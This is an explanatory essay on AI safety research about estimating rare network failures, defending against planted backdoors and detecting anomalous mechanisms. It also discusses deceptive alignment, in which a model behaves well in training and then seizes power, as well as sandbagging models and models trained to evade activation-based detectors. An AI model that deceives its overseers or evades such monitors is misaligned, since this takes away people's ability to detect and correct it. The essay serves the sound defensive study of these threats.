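A developer can run a network a billion times, never see the failure they specified, and still not know whether it would happen once in ten billion runs or never. This matters if the network will handle far more inputs than anyone can test, or if people will use it on inputs that make the failure more likely. ARC hopes to calculate the probability of such a failure from the network's structure, without needing to see one first.

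### Three independent conditions

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines a program that labels a network's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds for one input in a million, and someone who has studied the network knows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Estimating the conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in all. (That is a bare minimum, since a one-in-a-million condition has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in a million runs. With 100 million runs for each condition, the final estimate would typically be off by about 17 percent.)

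The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a phrase that makes all three hold at once. Each condition still holds for about one input in a million, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.001. But a catastrophe now happens at least once in a billion inputs, a billion times the estimated rate. The 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, because the chance that any of them contains the phrase is only 0.3 percent. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the network's structure.

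If the three conditions can be proved independent, their probabilities can be multiplied. Such a proof might be possible if each condition depends on a different part of the input and those parts vary independently. Without it, the three probabilities imply only that a catastrophe happens on at most one in a million inputs, since the conditions might always hold on the same inputs.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes how an estimate might work for a network that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to write convincing documents from 2032 because they would get details wrong, such as the president's name. Hilton suggests randomising those details, so that some document in the collection would be convincing even though nobody knows which. An algorithm might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and work out from the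 weights that the bad behaviour follows if all three fire, without identifying what makes each one fire. The algorithm would uncover something about how the failure happens, but nobody would have to supply this knowledge beforehand.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of network, some algorithm can reason from the network's structure and do at least as well as random sampling. ARC states it for a function M with weights θ, which takes a context c and a random input x. The task is to estimate the average of M over x. The algorithm receives:

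- the weights θ
- an explanation π of their structure, whose length is at most proportional to that of the weights
- the context c
- a tolerance ε.

It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. If G is its answer, the error must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)])^2\big] \ \le\ \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\big],$$

which is the error that sampling would have after 1/ε² runs. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm gets as much time as 10,000 runs would take. If the output is 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, the typical error can be at most 0.005.

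Without the context, the explanation could contain the answer, and the algorithm could copy it. The context prevents this because a short explanation can't list the answers for every possible context.

ARC also requires the algorithm to be mechanistic, a word it has not formally defined. A mechanistic algorithm should find the reason the average has the value it does, whereas sampling only lets us infer that a reason exists.

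ARC illustrates the difference with a circuit that has 100 yes-or-no inputs. A simple calculation suggests that the circuit outputs 1 for 50 percent of inputs, but the true figure is 49 percent. Testing about 10,000 random inputs would reveal the discrepancy but not its cause. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. With an explanation of this correlation, the algorithm could correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or perhaps the output depends on only the first ten inputs and happens to be 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would then consist of those ten inputs, and the algorithm would run all 1,024 cases because there is no further reason for the 49 percent.

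If the method had time to check only 512 cases, it could assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC aims only to match sampling, because knowing the structure helps only a little in cases like this.

As stated, the principle guarantees nothing about failures too rare to sample. If a failure is rarer than about one in N, an algorithm that always outputs 0 would satisfy the error bound for N samples. ARC hopes that a mechanistic algorithm that matches sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but it gives only reasons for this, not a proof.

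### From one layer to the next

The simplest mechanistic methods follow the distribution of values through the network, layer by layer. Mean propagation tracks only each unit's average. Covariance propagation also tracks how much each unit varies and how strongly each pair of units varies together. It treats the values in each layer as normally distributed.

For example, take two independent inputs x₁ and x₂, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network

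$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2).$$

We want the average of v. The values entering the first two ReLUs both have mean 0 and variance 1 (for the second, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1), and their covariance is 0.6. A ReLU turns the negative half of such values into zeros, so h₁ and h₂ each have

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341.$$

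The covariance of h₁ and h₂ is a series in ρ, the covariance before the ReLUs. Here the first two terms are nearly enough:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_1, h_2) \approx \frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} \approx 0.150 + 0.029 = 0.179.$$

The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.179 = 0.324, so its standard deviation is 0.569. If the difference were normally distributed, the average of v would be 0.399 × 0.569 = 0.227.

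| What the calculation tracks | Estimated average of v |
|---|---|
| Means | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.33 |
| Means, variances and covariances | 0.23 |
| (True value) | 0.18 |

The remaining error arises because h₁ − h₂ isn't normally distributed. The difference is exactly 0 whenever both units are off, which happens 35 percent of the time. Cumulant propagation can correct for departures from a normal distribution. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution, beginning with its means and covariances. The third and higher cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal. Tracking more of them can improve the estimate but takes more computation.

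### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), published by ARC, tested low probability estimation on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were short strings of tokens (words or pieces of text), such as fragments of Python code, with each token chosen independently of the others. The paper used a harmless event, the network outputting one particular token, as a stand-in for a failure.

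To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each network on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) of each kind. They then chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs. Most of these outputs would not appear in that many ordinary runs.

Importance sampling looks for failures by drawing inputs from a distribution in which they are more common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose a network fails only when two tokens are both red, and each is red one time in 1,000, so the true failure rate is one in a million. If the tester makes each token red half the time, a quarter of the runs fail. Each failure is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million, so the estimated failure rate is a quarter of that, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton's two versions of the method used gradients to find which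 tokens made the target output more likely.

Activation extrapolation estimates how likely a failure is without searching for one. It records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target output. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the last layer's values on each run into two parts, a and b, and assumes that they are independent. It can then combine the a from any run with the b from any other, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. If both parts contribute equally to the output, QLD needs about 10,000 runs to estimate a probability of one in 100 million, compared with about 100 million runs without it. It has no such advantage if only a affects the output.

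They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This is 0 for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The averages over the eight kinds of input were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token adjusted separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
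| Importance sampling, random walk through inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD, so searching for failures helped. But QLD still beat the best constant guess, usually when the target output hadn't appeared in any run, so ordinary runs contain some information about rare ones. More runs improved QLD only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the assumption that a and b are independent.

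They also describe a case where searching fails. SHA-256 is a hash function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would therefore find nothing, but treating the scrambled bits as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that output.

A later test by Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reversed the ranking. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for an estimate of 0, so they had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other outputs. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would normally have those probabilities. They repeated the test without the adjustment, fixed a bug in QLD, and used a score that stays finite at 0. The importance sampling methods often found no failing input for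 the rarest outputs, so they returned 0. On a version of the score that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, the importance sampling methods' averages for the three networks ranged from 225 to 707, while QLD's ranged from 47 to 67 (lower is better).

Parulekar and Liu's own method averaged between 17 and 51. It starts with 2,000 sets of internal values and discards the 60 percent furthest from producing the target output. It then replaces them with copies of the rest, moves the copies at random within the region reached so far, and repeats. If 40 percent survive each round, a one-in-a-billion output takes about 23 rounds, because 0.4²³ is roughly one in a billion. As in the three-condition example, the method estimates the probabilities of a series of fairly common steps and multiplies them, but each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the steps needn't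 be independent. QLD did better when the score penalised underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate the rarest outputs.

These results weaken the case that an estimator has to see a failure, at least when the failure is a single output token. They provide little evidence about whether understanding the network helps, since both methods use only values from its last layer. Those values can also be misleading, because a combination that would produce the target output may not correspond to any possible text.

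### Wide untrained networks

ARC's method for networks with random weights, cumulant propagation, goes through every layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wilson Wu and colleagues used it to estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any of them. They tested it on plain ReLU networks with 4 to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers.

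The two-term formula for covariance is very accurate when ρ is small, and in a random network 256 units wide, the covariance between two different units is typically of the order of 1/16. But a unit's variance is its covariance with itself, so for a unit with variance 1, ρ = 1 and the formula gives 0.330 instead of 0.341. Making the network wider doesn't reduce this error. The team therefore calculated variances separately and treated higher cumulants in a similar way. Without this and a related correction, the method's overall error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

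At width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth. The team proved that, for a fixed depth, the best version's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width if the required error is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials.

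These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling in practice, because the team has not seriously tried to optimise them for hardware.

To test rare events, the team replaced the last ReLU with a switch that turns on when its input exceeds 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing 0 once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower, around one in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was under 30 percent. At that probability, 5,695 runs have a 1 percent chance of producing any events. The algorithm beat every alternative the team tried until the probability was almost 10,000 times lower.

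For these networks, people can use the weights to derive the probability of an event they have never seen. But these events are easier to predict than many failures would be. A unit in a random network exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to have the same sign, so its rare values arise in the same way as its ordinary ones. A trigger in a trained network might have almost no effect on the values for ordinary inputs.

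Training can also make particular high-order relations between units important, and the current algorithm doesn't track these. ARC suggests adding "advice" that picks out the relations that matter, and updating it at each step of training. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, but the inductive step is still missing. ARC can't yet match sampling on AlgZoo's 432-parameter trained network.

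ARC and AIcrowd, which runs programming competitions, have turned the random case into a contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants get a limited computing budget to estimate a network's average outputs from its weights. After a warm-up round with 8 hidden layers, the organisers increased the depth to 32, because the existing algorithms get much worse with depth. One participant, jamesrahenry, writes in *predicting a network without running* that the networks are 256 units wide and the budget is far too small to solve the problem by sampling.

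The best warm-up entries appear to have combined a form of cumulant propagation with trained networks that take its estimates as inputs. If those networks learned from examples how far off those estimates tend to be, the final estimates are partly inductive. Such a correction could work well in the contest and still miss a failure unlike any in its examples.

### An estimate compared with a proof

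A proof covers even the least likely inputs, while a probability estimate is an average over a chosen distribution. A network that fails on one input in a billion can be expected to fail about ten times in ten billion inputs. An attacker who knows a failing input can cause as many failures as they like.

Choosing a broad input distribution helps, because if no input is more than K times as likely in use as in that distribution, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate under that distribution. But if a network fails only when a document convincingly indicates that the year is 2032, such a document might come up only once in 10³⁰ random attempts, so the estimator would have to detect a failure rate of around 10⁻³⁰. Wu and Hilton add that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the network could never meet the definition by accident.

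Even so, an estimate could be useful when nobody can produce a proof. Developers could compare networks by their estimates, or train a network to lower its estimate. With importance sampling, such training amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from failing inputs that someone has found. A method that needs no failing inputs could let developers train against failures that nobody has found. Wu and colleagues tried training with mechanistic estimates in a very small experiment, teaching a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Training could also lower the estimate without making failures rarer, for example by making QLD's two parts depend on each other.

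An estimate isn't an upper bound either. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on harmful behaviour. If a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs and all 1,048,576 combinations are equally likely, the true failure rate is either 0 or at least 1 in 1,048,576. A proof that the rate is below 1 in 1,048,576 would therefore prove that the network never fails. An estimate of one in a billion can't be the true rate. It means only that the estimation method detected no sign of failure, and one of the combinations could still cause one.

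## Whether access to the weights is enough when a failure is hidden

A network's weights fix its output on every input. If a network has 1,048,576 possible inputs and fails on one, someone with the weights can find that input by trying them all. A language model that reads 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10³⁰⁰ possible inputs, too many for anyone to try. Its weights determine which inputs trigger a failure, but someone with the weights may still have no feasible way to find them. Similarly, the digits of RSA-2048 determine its factors, but there is no known feasible way to compute them.

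Verification is NP-complete, so some networks are probably hard to check, but such networks might never turn up in practice. Cryptographers study problems that someone can make hard on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish some altered models from clean ones, even with full access to the weights.

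This limits proof as well as inspection. Suppose clean models of this kind never fail. A sound verifier can't certify the altered ones, because they do fail. If it could efficiently certify the clean ones, its answers could be used to tell the two apart, which contradicts the theorem. So no efficient verifier could prove from the weights that the clean models never fail, even though it's true. A cautious buyer can still refuse any model that a verifier fails to certify, but that would rule out the clean ones too.

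### A game between an attacker and a defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier task than judging a whole model. The defender only has to decide whether a particular input is a trigger when it comes up. The paper defines this task as a game involving a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

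1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which case it is.

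A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins this game with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with a probability of 1/2 for guessing.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is chosen at random. Suppose inputs are 20 bits long and all equally likely, and the class contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one input. The attacker picks an f that returns 1 only at some input a. The trigger x* is then drawn at random and is almost certainly not a, so f returns 0 at x* and f* must be the one function in the class that returns 1 there. The defender can therefore say "altered" whenever the function returns 1 at x*, and will be wrong about once in a million games.

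If the attacker can choose f after seeing x*, they can pick the f whose 1 is at x* and an f* whose 1 is at some other random input. This removes an existing exception at x* instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender almost always receives a function whose 1 is in a random place, along with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so they can only guess which function they have.

### Unlimited and limited defenders

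How small ε must be depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the temperature is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule answers 1 at 10 degrees and 0 at 20. For a defender with unlimited computation, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

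$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ stands for a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if ε is far below 1/VC.

The limit comes from a simple attack. If the class can produce every pattern of answers on some set of d inputs, the attacker uses only those inputs and flips the answer at one of them, x*. The new pattern differs from the old one on only one input in d and is just as ordinary.

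When the attacker has to change fewer inputs than that, the defender can win by learning. The defender draws random inputs, records the function's outputs, and uses them to predict the output on the input being tested. If the function's actual output differs from the prediction, that counts as a vote that the input is a trigger. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered one, and a known prediction method is wrong at most about once in 2,000 times. With enough votes from fresh samples, the defender wins at least 99.8 percent of games.

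This defence relies on knowing which class the function belongs to, and on functions in that class not usually having rare exceptions. It doesn't use the function's description.

That prediction method takes exponential time, but a faster one exists for any class that is efficiently PAC learnable. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly correct function from random examples. So every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. The converse is false, but the counterexample is a contrived class of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn this class, yet it is easy to defend because the attacker can't find another function in it that is close enough to the original. Christiano and colleagues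 haven't found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

With circuits built from ordinary logic gates, a defender can have enough information to detect a change but too little computing power to use it. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and its description takes a million bits. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, so their VC dimension is at most a million. If the attacker changes the answer on a single input out of 2¹⁰⁰, a defender with unlimited computation wins practically every game. Yet Christiano and colleagues prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that for polynomial-size circuits in general, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even with the circuit's full description and the suspicious input.

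One assumption behind the theorem is that people can obfuscate circuits, which means rewriting them so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits was the original. Since networks can imitate circuits, the theorem rules out an efficient method that works on every network, but not one that works on some of them.

### The depth of a leaf

Decision trees are a much easier case. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, one input in 2ᵏ reaches a given leaf at depth k.

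Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. Let the trigger x* reach a leaf at depth k in the original tree and at depth k* in the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of these leaves. Such inputs need to match x* on at most k + k* bits, so they make up at least 2^−(k+k*) of all inputs. Since the trees may disagree on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, k + k* must be at least 60.

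A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in a small tree. The chance that it reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more is at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. The trigger was chosen at random after the original tree was fixed, so k is almost certainly below 30, and k* is then above 30. The defender runs the tree once on the given input and rejects the input if it reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more.

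Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it is based on how the function computes its answer. It doesn't require knowing what the tree is for or which input is the trigger. It uses one general fact about failures, that a very rare exception in a small tree needs a long path.

It isn't clear how to extend this to other functions. Looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of values won't always catch a trigger in a logical formula. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input, although every gate in it receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. A defender could still catch that trigger by rewriting the formula in an equivalent form, if they knew which form to choose.

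### Failures that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues study planted triggers mainly as a stand-in for deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes this as the possibility that a system behaves well in training to get the chance to behave uncooperatively later. In the game, f would be a cooperative model, f* the deceptive one, and x* an input on which f* stops cooperating.

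The analogy fails because the defence depended on drawing the trigger at random after fixing an honest version of the model, and nobody draws a deceptive model's trigger that way. Learning-based defences look especially weak here because they replace the suspect function with a newly learned one, and a similar learning process may have produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues put more hope in mechanistic defences, which might identify the part of a network that detects whether it is in training, though they acknowledge that they have few examples.

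The developers of a deceptive model would have an advantage over the defender in the game, because they have the training data and the full training history. In the theorem about circuits, the defender could easily recognise the trigger if they had a secret number that the attacker used to make the function. So knowing where the weights came from can make detection feasible when the weights alone are not enough. This counts against the claim that a verifier needs only the weights and a specification, at least where someone may have hidden a failure.

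### Removing a failure without finding it

Taylor and colleagues restored two sandbagging models without finding their password, but with no guarantee beforehand that this would work. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove such guarantees for some simple kinds of task. They compare the method to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

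Suppose the correct output is 3 + 2x₁ − x₂ for inputs in the square where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. A model gives the correct output on 95 percent of the square. Somebody has altered its outputs on the rest, including a patch around x* = (0.2, 0.6). At x*, the model outputs 9 instead of 2.8.

To get an answer for x*, the defender queries the model at two other points instead. They pick the first at random, say (0.4, 0.5), and the second on the line from x* through the first, say (0.8, 0.3). The model outputs 3.3 and 4.3. The second point is three times as far from x* as the first. If the shorter distance is one step, the two points are two steps apart, so the output rises by 0.5 per step. Going back one step from the first point gives 2.8, which is the correct answer for x*.

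If either point lies in an altered region, the result could be anything. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, so the chance that at least one lies in an altered region is at most 10 percent. The defender repeats the procedure with 101 fresh pairs and takes the median. The attacker can move the median only if at least 51 pairs include a point in an altered region, and the probability of that is less than 1 in 10²².

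Goldwasser and colleagues choose the second point so that it too is distributed evenly over the whole set of inputs. If it were chosen evenly along the line, it could land in a small region too often. In a ten-dimensional ball, for example, the region within half a radius of the centre fills only 1/1,024 of the volume. If x* is at the centre, a point chosen evenly along a radius would land in that region half the time, and the attacker could alter the outputs throughout it with almost no loss of accuracy.

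Randomized smoothing, the earlier method that gives a guarantee using only queries, doesn't protect against this attacker. It queries the model at points close to x*, and the attacker can change the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood. The new method queries points spread across the input space, and a model that is accurate on average must be right on most of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues cover three families of right answers:

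- **Functions close to linear.** The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs n, whereas learning such a function from scratch takes at least about n examples. Small errors in the model's honest answers grow by a factor of about n, because in many dimensions the two points tend to be close together and far from x*. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version reduces this growth and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.
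- **Functions close to a polynomial of low degree d.** The defender asks about d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve. Errors can grow roughly as (nd²)ᵈ, which is already 729,000 for a cubic in ten variables.
- **Fourier-heavy functions of yes-or-no inputs.** These are sums of parity patterns (whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes") in which every pattern that occurs has substantial weight. They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. Here the defender recovers the patterns and builds a whole clean model, using some correctly labelled examples.

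The defender needs to know how the inputs are distributed and that the right answers belong to one of these families. They don't need access to the weights, or to know the trigger or how the failure happens. They can check that the model is accurate on average with a modest number of labelled examples.

In the defendability game, the attacker chose the task and the trigger was drawn at random. *Oblivious Defense* instead takes the task from nature and lets the attacker choose any trigger. The defender's aim is also weaker. They compute an answer that would be nearly the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, without trying to recover exactly what an unaltered model would have output.

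The guarantee is strong for tasks simple enough to have this structure, but nobody expects the right replies to a user's questions to lie close to a cubic polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. A language model would need a different relation between the answer to one question and the answers to random questions, and nobody has proposed such a relation with a proof.

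### Flagging unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without a theory of the task. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes the method and illustrates it with a model that predicts what a camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Researchers find the reason the model normally predicts a picture of the diamond, using training images where nobody has tampered with the camera. They then test whether the same reason explains its prediction on a new input.

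Normally, the camera's pictures show a diamond because there is a diamond, but if someone feeds the camera a fake video, the pictures look right because someone designed them to. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the hope of detecting tampering from this difference alone, without anyone having to anticipate how the tampering works.

The normal reason could be one of ARC's heuristic explanations. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on this plan, proposes finding the features of a model's activations that explain its good performance on normal data, then looking for outliers in those features. A feature might be the product of three activations. Suppose each activation is always +1 or −1 on normal inputs, with every pair of values equally common, but the product of all three is always +1. A detector that checks values singly or in pairs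 would miss an input that gives 1, 1 and −1. Checking the product would catch it, but someone has to know that the product matters.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that people may not need a deep description of each mechanism for this, as long as they can tell the mechanisms apart. Current tools are not good at telling them apart, since they show which features are active but not which mechanisms produced them.

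A model could also do harm for the same reason it normally behaves well. If it behaves well on the trusted inputs to gain power, and later seizes power for the same purpose, even a perfect detector might flag nothing. The method therefore depends on the model having good reasons for its behavior on the inputs that define "normal". The detector can also flag harmless outputs, since an unusual reason can be harmless. This error is less serious, but someone still has to decide whether a flagged output is a failure.

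### The experimental record

The first systematic tests used "quirky" language models, which researchers train to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. The detector learns only from easy Alice questions, then must pick out the Bob cases among hard questions. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the detector rates a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, reported an average of 0.95 with a simple method.

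That result was partly an artefact, because a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and held some out for testing. The best average fell to 0.85 on Mistral 7B and was 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Letting the detector see the whole batch of test questions, without labels, raised these to 0.94 and 0.79.

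The detectors' performance varied widely between tasks. The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic for both models. On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, although Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks. EleutherAI called the results on Llama discouraging.

The more mechanistic detectors estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, instead of just recording its activations. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of them consistently outperformed methods that use only activations. So the early results support ordinary statistical anomaly detection, but provide little evidence that understanding the mechanism helps.

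Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) got much better results with a different method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They randomly nudge the network's weights many times, and each time score how well the network still supports its original answer on the new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If nudges that damage the part that recognises wings lower the network's score on every normal photograph of an aeroplane, those scores rise and fall together. When the network calls a photograph an aeroplane because of a planted checkerboard pattern, the score for that photograph doesn't follow the others, so the detector flags it.

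They tested the method on image classifiers with planted triggers, in 25 combinations of attack and data set. The score combines how far a defence cuts the attack's success with how much it lowers ordinary accuracy, and a useless defence scores 0.5. For example, a defence that cut the attack's success from 100 to 10 percent and lowered accuracy by 4 points would score 0.93. Their best method that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best earlier defence. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the team chose the detection threshold that gave the highest score. When the trigger appeared in only 0.1 percent of the training data, the method's average fell to 0.63, not much above the score of a useless defence, while the best rival averaged 0.59.

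On language models, the new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. One model gave a hostile reply only when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The best detector based on activations scored 0.76 on it, and the new method scored 0.98. Another model was given extra training to make its activations look normal on the trigger, and the new method still separated its cases perfectly. But that training targeted detectors that read activations, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker trained a model against the new method. The theorem about circuits implies that some hidden failures would escape any efficient detector.

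Keenan and colleagues explain their success by arguing that a mechanism that leaves normal behaviour unchanged has to depend mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect that behaviour. Like the claim about deep leaves, this is a general claim about hidden failures and doesn't require knowing any particular one. It may hold less well for a failure that shares most of its machinery with normal behaviour, as Christiano expected malign failures to do.

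The method takes more computation than reading activations, and it needs a set of inputs on which people trust both the network's answers and the reasons for them. Clean examples are enough when the failure is a planted trigger, but nobody knows how to collect such a set for a model that might be deceiving people during ordinary use.

### What each defence has to know

| Defence | Access to the network | Knowledge of normal behaviour | Assumption about the failure |
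|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and voting | Answers on random inputs | Class of functions, typical inputs | It is rare, and chance picks the trigger |
| Depth of a leaf | The whole tree | The tree is small, all inputs equally likely | It is rare, and chance picks the trigger |
| Randomized queries | Answers only | Family of the right answers, distribution of inputs | It is rare |
| Anomaly detection | Weights or activations | Inputs handled for the normal reasons | Its mechanism differs from the normal one |

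None of these defences requires knowing the trigger or the particular failure mechanism, and two of them don't use the weights. Where reading the weights isn't feasible, the defender needs to know what normal behaviour looks like instead. For a large language model, only the trusted inputs in the last row seem obtainable, and the defence in that row has no proof.

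## Proofs that convince and proofs that explain

Someone with a certificate that a network satisfies a property may not know why it does. Whether they are missing anything depends on what "understanding" means, and the word has different meanings in the four positions on verification. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when a computer did a part of the proof of the four color theorem that nobody could check by hand.

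### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. To prove it, suppose some map needs five colours and take the smallest such map. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could shrink that country away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that its neighbours don't use.

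Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so proving the four colour theorem seems to require only a few cases. Alfred Kempe published an argument covering them all in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced that case with well over a thousand larger arrangements of countries. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of these arrangements. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours checking that none of them could occur in a smallest counterexample.

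The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that this wasn't a proof in the traditional sense. He expected a proof to be convincing and formalizable, and also surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so mathematicians believed the theorem partly because they trusted a machine. He compared them to imaginary Martians who revere a genius named Simon and accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

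Paul Teller answered that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, and that computers give people only another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians also rely on experience when they trust a long calculation on paper. Kempe's argument supports both replies, since anyone could survey it, yet it was wrong.

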